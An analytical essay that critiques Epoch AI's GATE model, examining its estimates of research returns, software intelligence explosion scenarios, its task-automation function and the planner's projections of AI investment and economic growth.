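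Whitfill and Wu estimated σ in two ways from the same 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got opposite results. The baseline specification gave 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which implies strong substitutes. The alternative specification, in which E is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, gave −0.10 (standard error 0.18), which implies strong complements. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

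The two specifications disagree because they imply opposite price trends. In the baseline, the input is compute, which became much cheaper relative to researchers over the period. Companies bought so much more of it that its share of their budgets rose, which is how substitutes behave. In the other specification, the input is near-frontier experiments, which became more expensive relative to researchers because training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper. Companies still spent a larger share of their budgets on them, as they would if researchers couldn't replace experiments.

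The sample is small, and it also lacks direct figures for research compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. It also puts training compute on both sides of the alternative regression, which is partly why the regression explains 98% of the variation.

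The ratio may be far off. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its R&D compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. The baseline estimate wouldn't be biased if the error were the same everywhere, but it could be if the ratio changed over time. The baseline is also less robust than Whitfill and Wu suggest. Calculating compute prices in another way lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold, although they describe all their checks as giving qualitatively similar results.

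Small experiments could ease the bottleneck. If results from training runs a thousandth the size of the largest ones also hold for the largest ones, a company can run a thousand times as many experiments with the same compute. This constant multiplier doesn't change the conditions in the table, but AI that kept getting better at extrapolating from small runs would. However, some algorithms bring large gains only at large scale, as the comparison of Transformers with LSTMs suggested.

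Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which AI capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. If T stops growing, better algorithms make no difference once A reaches T. But they suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because compute was growing. With a fixed stock of chips, human or AI researchers would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs.

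AI companies could directly measure how much labour and compute each limit their research progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving teams randomly chosen amounts of both, using AI labour in place of people to cut costs. An even cheaper option is for a company to ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Forethought's case for acceleration

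Forethought has published the most developed argument that software progress could accelerate by itself. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider AI that can fully automate AI research. They argue that the measured returns to research are high enough for the feedback to overcome diminishing returns, even without additional chips. Training a new system takes months and experiments use a lot of compute, but they conclude that there are possible workarounds for these obstacles. In particular, better algorithms have historically made both training and experiments more efficient, so both could get faster as software improves.

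This answers only part of the bottleneck objection. After a tenfold gain in S, an experiment that needs a system of a given capability takes a tenth of the compute, but one that has to match the physical scale of the largest training run still needs as much compute as before. A developer can also use the gain either to cut a 90-day training run to nine days and get an equally capable system, or to keep the run at 90 days and get a better one, but not both.

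Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025) gives a probability of about 60% that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. A year of progress here means the recent yearly gain from compute and software combined, but software alone would have to deliver it. The paper focuses on how much automation speeds up research at first and how far software is from its limits. Like Eth and Davidson's paper, it relies heavily on returns estimated by Besiroglu and colleagues in 2024, probably in the same study that gave GATE its value for software. So the two models' agreement that r is above 1 isn't independent evidence.

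If the largest training runs grow 4.1-fold a year and software efficiency doubles each year, three years of progress amount to a 550-fold gain. Under GATE's parameters for labour, a developer would need about 130 times as much research labour as today to achieve this gain in one year through software alone, assuming no ceiling on software efficiency. With a ceiling of 10⁴, it would need about 440 times as much. Ten years of progress would be a gain of more than 10⁹, which exceeds the highest ceiling that GATE's users can choose.

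It is unclear whether the world's chips could run that many researchers. *GATE* assumes that one digital worker on the hardest tasks needs about 10²⁴ effective FLOP a year. At that rate, all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could run 600,000 of them, or 12 times the 50,000 human researchers that GATE assumes. GATE derives its figure from an estimate of the human brain's computation, about 3 × 10²² FLOP a year. If a digital worker needed only that much, the same chips could run 20 million, or 400 times the number of human researchers. Both counts assume that all the chips run digital workers, with none left for experiments or customers. But the stock of chips keeps growing, so the later full automation arrives, the larger the initial jump could be.

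### How strong the feedback was in 2026

Today AI does only part of the research, so research effort rises less than in proportion to S. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this in their threshold for a self-sustaining acceleration, which is one that continues without any growth in human labour or compute:

r × (growth in research effort per point of AI capability) × (points of capability gained per unit increase in ln S) > 1

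They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmarks using the *Rosetta Stone* method. The index rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute, or 4.5 points per doubling, and they assume that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. They set r to 1 because both algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have roughly tripled each year. The threshold for the remaining term is then 1 / 6.5, so each additional point on the index has to raise research effort by about 15%.

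They estimate the actual figure at 9%. Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's models, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's coding agent. Studies from around that time didn't clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The whole product is about 0.56, a little over half of what a self-sustaining acceleration requires.

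Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation, and plausible changes to its inputs could raise or lower the result. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses in its essay on software progress, rather than threefold, the same method gives r = 2.1 and a product of about 1.2, above the threshold of 1. But the reported fourfold gain is very likely too high. A survey of technical workers by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, found self-reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold. Those figures lower the product to between 0.14 and 0.28, and it stays well below 1 even with r = 2.1. Gains in human productivity also overstate gains in research effort, because people are only one of the inputs to research.

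Anthropic published the survey alongside a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the fourfold gain and the 16 points may not describe the same model.

The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the feedback probably strengthened over that time. If one of the two doublings in the fourfold gain had come with the last four points, each of those points would have raised productivity by about 19%. We can't tell from the average whether this happened, so the calculation is reasonable evidence that feedback wasn't strong enough over the period as a whole, but weaker evidence about its strength at the end.

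### What the laboratories measure

Cunningham and colleagues collect several other figures that AI companies publish on their own use of AI. All of them are rising, but none measures how much AI speeds up improvements in algorithms.

Anthropic reports that its engineers added roughly eight times as many lines per day to the company's shared code in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But code is only one part of research, and AI may write longer programs than people would for the same purpose. OpenAI reports that the share of its research compute used for running coding agents and similar tools grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. That share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%. This growth in use suggests that OpenAI's researchers find AI valuable, but it doesn't measure how much they gain from it.

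Anthropic has also compared its models' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. This comparison comes closer to measuring research ability, but choosing well at individual points in a project is easier than running the project.

AI researchers can do well on tasks with a measurable goal, but their returns can diminish quickly. According to Cunningham and colleagues, models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging. METR tested how much AI agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, as METR spent more on running them. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about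 $2,500 for each 1% speed-up, but their returns diminished much more slowly. The curve for the agents comes from a single run, so its exact shape is uncertain. If this pattern holds generally, multiplying the number of AI researchers would help less than λ = 0.4 implies.

AI may also speed up some parts of software research more than others. Suppose training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's compute to zero, total efficiency would at most double. Some improvements, such as making fuller use of a chip's peak speed, also have low limits. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes little compute, as in speeding up inference, and less with new network designs, which take a lot of compute to test. They therefore think temporary "growth spurts" are likely, in which software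 progress accelerates until the parts that AI can't improve slow it down.

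## From effective compute to automated tasks

Algorithmic progress affects GATE's economy only through the work that AI can do. *GATE* numbers all human work tasks from 0 (easiest for AI) to 1 (hardest), so task 0.47 is harder for AI than 47% of all tasks.

### The automation function

The share of tasks that AI can do, f, depends on effective training compute, C:

f = f₀ when C is at or below B

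f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log B) / (log T − log B) when C is between B and T

f = 1 when C is above T

f₀ is the share already automated in 2025, 10% by default. T is the compute needed to automate everything, 10^36.5 eFLOP. B is the threshold at which AI starts to automate additional tasks. Users don't set B directly. They set a "FLOP gap fraction", which is the distance from B to T divided by the distance from the initial largest training run to T. With the default of 0.55, and distances in orders of magnitude:

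initial run: log₁₀(5 × 10²⁵) = 25.7

distance to full automation: 36.5 − 25.7 = 10.8

FLOP gap: 0.55 × 10.8 = 5.9

threshold: 36.5 − 5.9 = 30.6

At 10³³ eFLOP, AI can therefore do 0.1 + 0.9 × (33 − 30.6) / 5.9, or about 47% of tasks. Until training compute reaches the threshold, about 70,000 times that of the initial run, increasing it does not automate any more tasks. Above the threshold, each tenfold increase in C adds 15% of all tasks, and each doubling adds 4.6%.

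The paper supports the initial 10% with two rough arguments. One works backwards from the share of world output spent on computing. The other uses a study by Acemoglu and Restrepo, who found a net change of about 10% in the task content of production between 1987 and 2017, though their figure covers all automation, not only AI. The choice has little effect later on, since varying f₀ from 5% to 20% moves the automated share at 10³³ only from 44% to 53%.

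The model uses a straight line on a logarithmic scale for convenience, but any other rising curve would work. An optional add-on includes curves that are indistinguishable from the default until they level off below 100%. The default curve never levels off this way because, as Epoch AI explained when announcing the model, any task becomes automatable once enough compute and innovations accumulate.

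Putting all tasks on one line also means that plumbing differs from translation only in how much compute it needs. The paper acknowledges that this ignores differences between manual and cognitive work. It also leaves out new tasks, such as taking part in medical trials of drugs that AI has developed, an example Ben Golub gives in his review for Epoch AI. If automation creates enough such work, AI could do every task that existed in 2025 and people would still have jobs.

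### Trading training for inference

A system can often do better if it computes for longer. A chess program can search more moves ahead, and a language model can write many answers and pick the best. GATE represents this by letting inference compute substitute for training compute:

C = C_T × ι^(1/m)

C_T is the compute of the largest training run, ι is the largest factor by which extra inference can raise the compute used to run a task, and m is the number of orders of magnitude of inference compute that replace one order of magnitude of training compute. The automation function takes the result, C, as its input. By default ι is 10⁵ and m is 2, so the maximum extra inference has the same effect as multiplying training compute by 10^2.5, or about 316. With that inference, AI starts automating new tasks when the largest run reaches 10^28.1 eFLOP instead of 10^30.6, and can do every task at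 10³⁴ instead of 10^36.5.

Both parameters come from a 2023 study by Villalobos and Atkinson of several techniques for trading training compute against inference compute. Depending on the task, inference compute could rise by two to six orders of magnitude in exchange for less training compute. GATE assumes four, plus one more for overtraining (training a small model for longer so that it takes less compute to run). According to the paper, combined techniques rarely span more than "a few" orders of magnitude, so a total of five seems high. Across the ranges users can set, the trade is equivalent to between 0.75 and 7 orders of magnitude of training compute.

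GATE applies the same trade-off to every task. Generating many answers works best when a computer can check which one is right, as in much of programming and mathematics. It helps less with work whose quality becomes clear only months later, so GATE's default probably overstates how much inference can extend a model's abilities across the whole economy.

### How many digital workers

A digital worker is enough running AI to do as much of a task as one person. To get the number of them on a task, GATE divides the inference compute assigned to the task by the running cost of one worker. For task i, that cost in eFLOP per year is

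R = max(1, C_i / C_T)^m × 10^(15 + 9 × i)

C_i is the training compute at which the automation function reaches task i. The second factor is the minimum compute needed to run the task, which rises from 10¹⁵ for the easiest task to 10²⁴ for the hardest. The paper bases the lower figure on an early program for reading printed characters, which used about a million operations per character and read 20 characters a second. It bases the upper figure on the estimate for the human brain, raised to account for the brain's efficiency. Users can move the lower figure by two orders of magnitude in either direction, and can widen or narrow the gap between the easiest and hardest tasks by the same amount.

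The first factor is a penalty for using a model with too little training. Task 0.47 needs 10³³ eFLOP of training, so its running cost depends on the largest run as follows:

| Largest training run (eFLOP) | Cost of one digital worker (eFLOP/year) | Workers that 10²⁸ eFLOP/year can run |
|---|---|---|
| 10³³ or more | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | 590 million |
| 10³² | 1.7 × 10²¹ | 5.9 million |
| 10³¹ | 1.7 × 10²³ | 59,000 |
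| 10^30.5 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 5,900 |
| Less than 10^30.5 | Not possible | None |

The amount in the last column, 10²⁸, is GATE's entire inference compute at the start of 2025.

In GATE, a task can be automatable long before anyone would want to automate it, so the share of tasks that AI can do is an upper limit on the share that it actually does. When the largest run reaches 10³⁴, f is 100%, but a single digital worker on the hardest task would need 10²⁹ eFLOP a year, ten times the world's initial inference compute.

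The planner can reduce the compute needed to run these tasks by training a larger model. Increasing the training run from 10³² to 10³³ eFLOP takes a one-time 9 × 10³² eFLOP. On task 0.47, the larger model would have to do about 540 billion worker-years of work to save as much compute as the extra training used. On task 0.70, the hardest task the smaller model can do, it would take 5 million worker-years. Extra training is therefore most useful for the hardest tasks AI can already do and for the new tasks it makes possible.

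Golub found this part of the model unclear. He asked for an explicit "production function" for large models because the largest models generally have the highest prices per token, whereas in GATE a larger training run never makes a task more expensive. He wondered whether GATE assumes that larger models need fewer tokens because they solve problems more directly, or whether companies charge high prices partly to recover their training costs.

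If developers expand parameters and data equally, a model with ten times the training compute has about 3.2 times as many parameters and needs about 3.2 times as much compute to produce each token. Under GATE's formula, the compute needed to perform a task beyond the smaller model's training falls 100-fold, so the larger model must finish the task with about 1/316 of the tokens. Such a reduction is possible when the smaller model succeeds only once in hundreds of attempts, but the paper offers no evidence that it holds for tasks in general. For easy tasks, GATE assumes that the largest model does the work with no extra compute. Developers can get close to this by using small models for simple jobs, so the assumption seems harmless.

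### Where the full-automation requirement comes from

The figure of 10^36.5 comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who compared AI training with biological processes such as evolution and the workings of the human brain. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, she chose five intuitively compelling guesses and took a weighted average of them. GATE's range for T, from 10^33 to 10^41, spans a factor of 100 million and reflects the spread of her distribution.

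GATE also uses Cotra's number as the requirement for full automation, but she estimated the requirement for "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an economic impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Such AI might not have to do every task, so full automation could need more compute than her figure. She also stated the requirement for 2020 algorithms, while an eFLOP in GATE is worth one FLOP with 2025 algorithms, and the paper mentions no conversion. If software efficiency doubled every year in between, the same requirement would be 32 times smaller in GATE's units, or about 10³⁵. Taking Cotra's estimate as given, the missing conversion makes GATE's default too high.

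If the physical compute used in the largest training run keeps growing 4.1-fold a year and software efficiency keeps doubling annually, effective training compute grows about 8.3-fold a year, or 0.92 orders of magnitude. An error of one order of magnitude in the requirement then shifts the date of full automation by 13 months. The table counts years from the start of 2025 and includes the default trade-off between training and inference compute.

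| Full-automation requirement (eFLOP) | Threshold (eFLOP) | Tasks AI can do at 10³³ | Years until new automation starts | Years until AI can do all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | 10^29.0 | 100% | 0.9 | 5.2 |
| 10^35.5 | 10^30.1 | 58% | 2.1 | 8.0 |
| 10^36.5 (default) | 10^30.6 | 47% | 2.6 | 9.1 |
| 10^37.5 | 10^31.0 | 38% | 3.1 | 10.1 |
| 10⁴¹ | 10^32.6 | 14% | 4.8 | 14.0 |

The dates are surprisingly close together given how little anyone knows about the requirement. One reason is that effective compute is growing so fast. Another is that GATE defines the gap as a fraction of the total distance, so the threshold moves by only 0.45 orders of magnitude for each order of magnitude in the requirement. The dates stay this close only if effective compute keeps growing at this pace. If training runs stopped getting larger and software kept improving at its current rate, each order of magnitude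 would take 3.3 years instead of 13 months.

### The FLOP gap

The idea of a FLOP gap comes from Davidson, whose summary for the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving estimates the gap's size and how quickly AI developers will cross it. That speed is the sum of the growth rates of software efficiency, hardware efficiency and spending on the largest training run. The smaller the gap, the faster AI goes from automating a little to automating everything.

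*GATE* cites "only weak evidence" for the size of the threshold. Some studies predict that AI could automate a substantial amount of work over the next decade, so the paper places the threshold a decade of growth away. It puts that growth at five orders of magnitude, which takes the largest run to about 10^30.5. But the five orders seem to refer to physical compute, while the threshold is in effective compute, which grows by 0.92 orders of magnitude a year, or about nine in a decade. A threshold ten years away would therefore be near 10^34.9 and leave a gap fraction of only 0.15, far below the paper's recommended range of 0.4 to 0.8. With the threshold at 10^30.5, the model reaches it in 5.3 years, or in 2.6 with the inference trade.

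The gap is also defined inconsistently. The automation function measures it from the point where AI can do 10% of tasks, while the formula in the appendix measures it from 20%. Under the appendix's definition, the rise would start at 10^29.8 and AI could do 53% of tasks at 10^33. One heading gives the default as 0.52, while the table and text give 0.55, but this changes the share by only three percentage points.

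The recommended range matters more. At 10³³, 27% of tasks are automated with a fraction of 0.4 and 64% with a fraction of 0.8, although the date of full automation is the same. This early part of the curve matters economically because, as Potlogea and Ho note, growth in GATE may exceed 20% a year with only 30% of tasks automated. The range also excludes very abrupt transitions, partly because a very small gap makes the curve so steep that GATE's solver can become unreliable.

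### Capability indices and time horizons as an alternative

Measurements of actual AI systems could replace some of this guesswork. The *Rosetta Stone* study by Ho and colleagues includes a formula for converting its capability score into a time horizon:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × score − 4.58)

With the average slope of 0.168 points per unit of ln C, the time horizon grows in proportion to C^0.62, since 3.69 × 0.168 = 0.62. A tenfold increase in effective training compute makes the horizon about four times as long.

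Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) derived a similar formula in a different way in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They started from the steady exponential growth of both METR's time horizons and OpenAI's research compute between about 2019 and 2025, and assumed that algorithmic progress depends only on compute for experiments. Under that assumption, both trends can hold only if the time horizon is proportional to effective training compute raised to a constant power. Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore halve the growth rate of the time horizon.

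They checked this on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use the same algorithms. They inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark, and 95% after they corrected for how efficiently each model used its training compute. The estimated power was 0.454, so a tenfold increase in compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long.

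The difference between the two powers, 0.62 and 0.454, probably comes from which models are in the samples, both of which are very small. With only Llama 3.1 from the *Rosetta Stone* study, which has a slope of 0.12, the first method gives 3.69 × 0.12 = 0.44, close to 0.454.

It is also unclear whether the power is constant. In Whitfill and colleagues' data, the gains level off slightly for the largest models, and a curve that allows for this fits a little better. The choice of curve has a large effect on forecasts. They combined their model with OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. The slowdown delays AI that can do week-long tasks by two years if the power is constant and by seven if the gains diminish.

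The first trend may not have been steady either. Ho and colleagues found that capability growth nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 points a year. They also cite a possible drop in the doubling time of METR's time horizons, from seven months to four. This evidence is only suggestive, because their method detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated cases that had none. If the acceleration is real, it would mean that the relation between compute and time horizon can shift when methods change, as they did with reasoning models.

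Even so, this relation seems a better foundation than comparisons with evolution. Whitfill and colleagues measured it in real systems over about four orders of magnitude of training compute, but GATE has to extend it over almost eleven.

### From capability to a share of the economy

To convert a time horizon, which is a task length, into the share of tasks that GATE uses, we need to know how long the economy's tasks are. Suppose the tasks AI can't yet do are evenly spread in length on a logarithmic scale, with as many between one and ten hours as between ten and a hundred. Then the share of tasks shorter than the time horizon rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, which is GATE's automation function.

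This gives a rough check on the FLOP gap. Over 5.9 orders of magnitude, the time horizon grows about 500-fold with an exponent of 0.454 and 4,800-fold with an exponent of 0.62. If the longest tasks take a working year of 2,000 hours, the shortest remaining tasks take four hours or 25 minutes, respectively. Both are believable, so the gap looks reasonable even though the argument for it is weak.

The position of the curve is much harder to check. OpenAI's o1, one of the best models at the start of 2025, scores 2.28, which converts to a time horizon of about 46 minutes. A horizon of one working year is 2,600 times as long and would take 5.5 to 7.5 more orders of magnitude of effective compute. If GATE's initial run stands in for o1's undisclosed training compute, AI would reach that horizon at an effective compute between 10^31.2 and 10^33.2. At those levels, GATE's function implies that AI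 can automate 20% to 50% of tasks. If o1, as a reasoning model, already used the full inference trade, the same calculation gives 58% to 88%. So AI that can do a year's worth of programming could correspond to automating anywhere from 20% to 88% of all work.

Time horizons also depend on the success rate required. METR's main figure uses a 50% success rate, which is too low for most jobs. Under OpenAI's spending projections, Whitfill and colleagues expect AI to complete month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, four years later than the simple trend implies. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. An employer who needs 99% reliability would have to wait longer or pay people to check the results.

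METR's tasks come from software work, and the benchmarks behind capability indices are also narrow. Ho and colleagues warn that benchmarks often lack realism, lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and fall far short of covering economically useful work. They cite an analysis of nearly the same data that found a second dimension of ability, with strong coding at one end and strong vision and mathematics at the other. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, at 166, and led on mathematics benchmarks but not on software engineering. A company automating programming could have done better with a lower-ranked model.

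Neither measure weights tasks by what employers pay for them, which is necessary for measuring a share of the economy. With data on tasks from many occupations, including their wages, typical lengths and the reliability employers demand, researchers could estimate GATE's curve instead of assuming it, at least for the part that AI has already reached.

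## The investment loop and its results

Once AI can do a task, GATE's macroeconomic module calculates how much more the economy produces. A planner then decides how much of that output to spend on further compute and research.

### Output when tasks depend on one another

*GATE* calculates world output as

Y = A × T^0.65 × K^0.35

K is ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines, A is a constant and T is effective labour. Users can add a resource in fixed supply, such as land, but by default it has no weight. T combines the work on all tasks:

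T = (average of T_i^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

T_i is the number of human and digital workers on task i. The substitution parameter ρ is −0.65 by default, which makes tasks complements. If AI multiplies the work on half of all tasks by 100, T rises 2.7-fold, and adding more digital workers to those tasks could never bring the total increase above 2.9-fold. Economists call this drag from the remaining tasks the Baumol effect.

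The paper's source for ρ is a survey that puts the elasticity of substitution in the US economy between 0.45 and 0.87. Converting both ends to values of ρ and averaging them gives −0.69, which the paper reports as −0.65. A bigger problem is that the survey concerns how easily capital replaces labour, while ρ in GATE describes how easily one task replaces another.

There may be no single correct value of ρ. In the podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025), the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin point out that GATE uses the same ρ for every pair of tasks, even trimming a hedge and driving a bus, though they add that macroeconomists do this all the time. Golub mainly objected that ρ never changes. AI that now makes experienced workers more valuable might later supervise or replace them.

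By default, people whose tasks AI takes over move immediately to tasks it can't do. An optional setting keeps everyone in their original task. The next table shows how far output can rise above its level at 10% automation, GATE's starting point, if digital workers are plentiful on every automated task.

| Share of tasks automated | People change tasks, capital fixed | People stay put, capital fixed | People change tasks, capital grows with output |
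|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.5-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.9-fold |
| 50% | 2.6-fold | 1.8-fold | 4.4-fold |
| 70% | 6.1-fold | 3-fold | 16-fold |
| 90% | 38-fold | 9-fold | 260-fold |

At 100%, human labour no longer limits output at all. Digital workers and capital can then both grow through investment.

How fast output grows depends on how quickly AI takes over tasks. If effective training compute keeps growing by 0.92 orders of magnitude a year, GATE's automation function adds 14% of all tasks each year. With 30% of tasks automated and capital fixed, output would then grow at these continuous rates:

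| ρ | People change tasks | People stay put |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 (weakest bottlenecks in GATE's range) | 78% | 65% |
| −0.65 (default) | 33% | 20% |
| −5 (strongest) | 16% | 3% |

Growth in GATE's own simulations is lower because tasks AI has only just learned take a lot of compute to run. But the table helps explain why even much stronger bottlenecks usually didn't prevent a large acceleration, a result that surprised Potlogea and Ho. When people can change tasks, automation frees them to work on the tasks that limit output. Growth stays low only if tasks are strong complements and people can't switch between them. Potlogea and Ho's published run without reallocation keeps ρ at −0.65, so it doesn't test that combination.

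### What the planner chooses

Each year the planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research, and divides effective compute between training and inference. The aim is to maximise the sum over all years of

e^(−(β − n) × t) × (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η)

where c is consumption per person, n is population growth (0.25% a year) and β is the rate at which the planner discounts the future (5% a year). The parameter η, 1.45 by default, sets how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. To someone ten times as rich, an extra dollar is worth 10^1.45, or about 28, times less. So the planner has a strong reason to consume now if AI is going to make everyone rich later, and will invest heavily only if the returns are enormous. Benzell thinks GATE may still understate how much people would cut their saving if they expected such a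 future.

The model is too complex to solve with algebra, so GATE's software searches for the best plan by gradient descent. It starts with a guess for every decision, calculates total welfare, and repeatedly adjusts the decisions in whatever direction raises welfare. The software plans over 160 years to get reliable results for the first 80, and with five independent decisions a year, it has 800 numbers to adjust. This kind of search can stop at a plan that is better than similar plans but isn't the best overall. As a check, the software also solves a much simpler version of the problem and gives a warning if the simpler plan does better. Epoch AI advises users who get a strange result to change the parameters slightly and see whether the result persists.

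### The default results

With the default settings, the planner invests about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, and world output grows by 23% in 2027. According to Potlogea and Ho, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, but growth above 30%, the usual threshold for "explosive" growth, requires AI that can do 50% to 70% of them. Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* three months earlier put initial investment lower, at nearly $20 trillion a year, and neither document explains the difference.

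These results are extreme even among forecasts of AI's effects. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares forecasts, including Epoch AI's, in which AI adds between 0.1% and 30% to annual growth over a decade.

The planner invests so much because full automation would be so valuable. Potlogea and Ho put the world's total pay for labour at around $50 trillion a year, much of which would go to AI under full automation. Achieving that even one year earlier could justify spending trillions. Much of the money initially comes from funds that would otherwise go to ordinary investment. The paper puts world saving at 27% of output, and the $25 trillion invested in AI is 23% of GATE's starting output of $110 trillion, so AI would absorb most of what the world normally saves.

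In GATE, adjustment costs take up nearly all of the spending on chips. The announcement says investment in compute may exceed 10% of world output, or $11 trillion. At GATE's starting stock, the cost equation converts $11 trillion a year into about $43 billion worth of chips, and the other 99.6% goes to adjustment costs. A more realistic cost curve would give the planner far more compute per dollar, but it is hard to tell whether the planner would then spend more or less without rerunning the model.

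GATE implies extraordinary growth before 2030 even if investment never comes close to the planner's optimum, as long as the trends in compute and software hold. For AI to be capable of 30% of tasks, GATE requires a largest training run of about 10^29.4 eFLOP, or 4,800 times the initial run, assuming the default tradeoff between training and inference. At the trend rate of 0.92 orders of magnitude a year, effective training compute would reach that level at the start of 2029, only about two years later than in the default simulation. If the chip stock kept growing at its recent pace, it could by then run a few billion digital workers even on the hardest of those tasks.

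### Adding frictions

Potlogea and Ho call 23% growth in 2027 "extremely unlikely" and describe three optional add-ons that make the model less aggressive.

The "R&D wedge" represents research benefits that spill over to competitors and the public, which lead companies to invest less than would be best for society. The planner divides research spending by a factor ξ when judging its effect. Potlogea and Ho set ξ to 10 and found that initial investment barely changed. This is probably because progress depends on spending to the power 0.14, so dividing spending by 10 lowers its perceived effect by only 28% (10^−0.14 is 0.72). If nothing else changed, the planner would cut research by about 30%, whereas a company that captured only a tenth of the benefits would cut it by about 93%. The wedge also doesn't apply to chip purchases, although competition would pass much of their benefit on to customers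 too. Its small effect is therefore weak evidence that spillovers don't matter.

(The paper's formula for the marginal return with a wedge also seems to lack a factor of 1/ξ. As printed, a wedge of 10 would make research look about seven times more rewarding. Potlogea and Ho's results suggest that the software doesn't work this way.)

The second add-on is investor uncertainty. By default, the planner knows that full automation is possible and exactly how much compute it requires. With the add-on, the planner considers several possible limits to automation and rules each one out when AI passes it. Potlogea and Ho gave a 50% probability to a limit of 30% of tasks and 50% to no limit. The highest limit the planner considers is always the true one, so doubt can delay investment but is always wrong.

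Epoch AI's documentation also updates these beliefs differently from the paper. In its example, investors assign a 50% probability to AI being able to automate at most half of all tasks, 30% to a limit of 80% of tasks, and 20% to full automation. Once AI passes the halfway point, the documentation splits the discarded 50% evenly between the other two possibilities, which gives 55% and 45%. The paper's formula keeps the remaining probabilities in proportion, as the ordinary rules of probability require, which gives 60% and 40%.

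The third add-on keeps people in their original tasks. The results are:

| Settings | Result |
|---|---|
| Default | AI investment starts at 24% of world output |
| R&D wedge | Initial investment barely changes |
| R&D wedge and uncertainty | AI investment starts at about 15% of world output |
| Default | Growth may exceed 20% with 30% of tasks automated |
| All three add-ons | Growth of 12% with 40% of tasks automated |

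With all three, growth still becomes explosive around full automation. Before that, the world economy grows at 12%, about as fast as the fastest-growing East Asian economies of the twentieth century. Potlogea and Ho warn that adding ever more bottlenecks could amount to forcing the model to produce a preferred answer. This is a fair worry, but the default settings are also a choice, and GATE limits which settings users can choose. When Benzell entered the highest compute requirement that the online version accepts, growth still reached 10% in 2030. He and Fradkin argue that a tool for exploring scenarios should at least allow one in which growth doesn't take off.

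### Optimal and actual investment

Actual investment has been a small fraction of the planner's. Buyers spent $196 billion on AI chips in 2025, less than 1% of the planner's $25 trillion. Epoch AI expected all AI capital spending to reach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, which is 4% of the planner's figure. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its publications, reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's spending was growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

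World growth is less of a test so far, because the 23% projection is for 2027. That rate would be seven or eight times the recent average of about 3% a year. Benzell and Fradkin both put its probability at around one in a thousand. They argue that growth this broad would have to include miners working by hand and cleaners in poor countries, whose work AI could hardly transform in two years.

Training runs are harder to compare, since developers often don't disclose their compute. GATE treats all training in the world as one continuous run that never stops growing. Benzell would divide its compute by five because leading developers duplicate each other's work. At the trend rate, this would delay automation by about nine months. A slowdown in compute growth would delay it much more. Epoch AI found that training compute hardly grew in the year before its 2026 essay on software progress. If the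 largest run stopped growing and software efficiency kept doubling every year, AI would take about 12 years, rather than four, to become capable of 30% of tasks.

The $25 trillion is the investment that would be best for the representative household if GATE's assumptions were true. Real investors don't know how automation will unfold, and they keep only part of its benefits. They also can't redirect a quarter of the world's output. Potlogea and Ho add that investors may fear regulation or special taxes on AI profits, or may find it hard to believe in a future so unlike the past. These factors could keep investment far below the optimum even if GATE's estimate of it were correct.

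The mismatch is still informative. Golub notes that, apart from research spillovers, a planner's solution is also the market outcome when markets are sufficiently complete. The $25 trillion is therefore what well-informed investors would spend in an idealised market, and the add-ons are meant to bring the model closer to a real market. With both the wedge and uncertainty switched on, investment in the model is still about $16 trillion, at least 16 times the 2026 rate. Either investors are missing a huge opportunity or they can see something important that GATE omits. Potlogea and Ho accept both possibilities and say that they can't identify the main cause.

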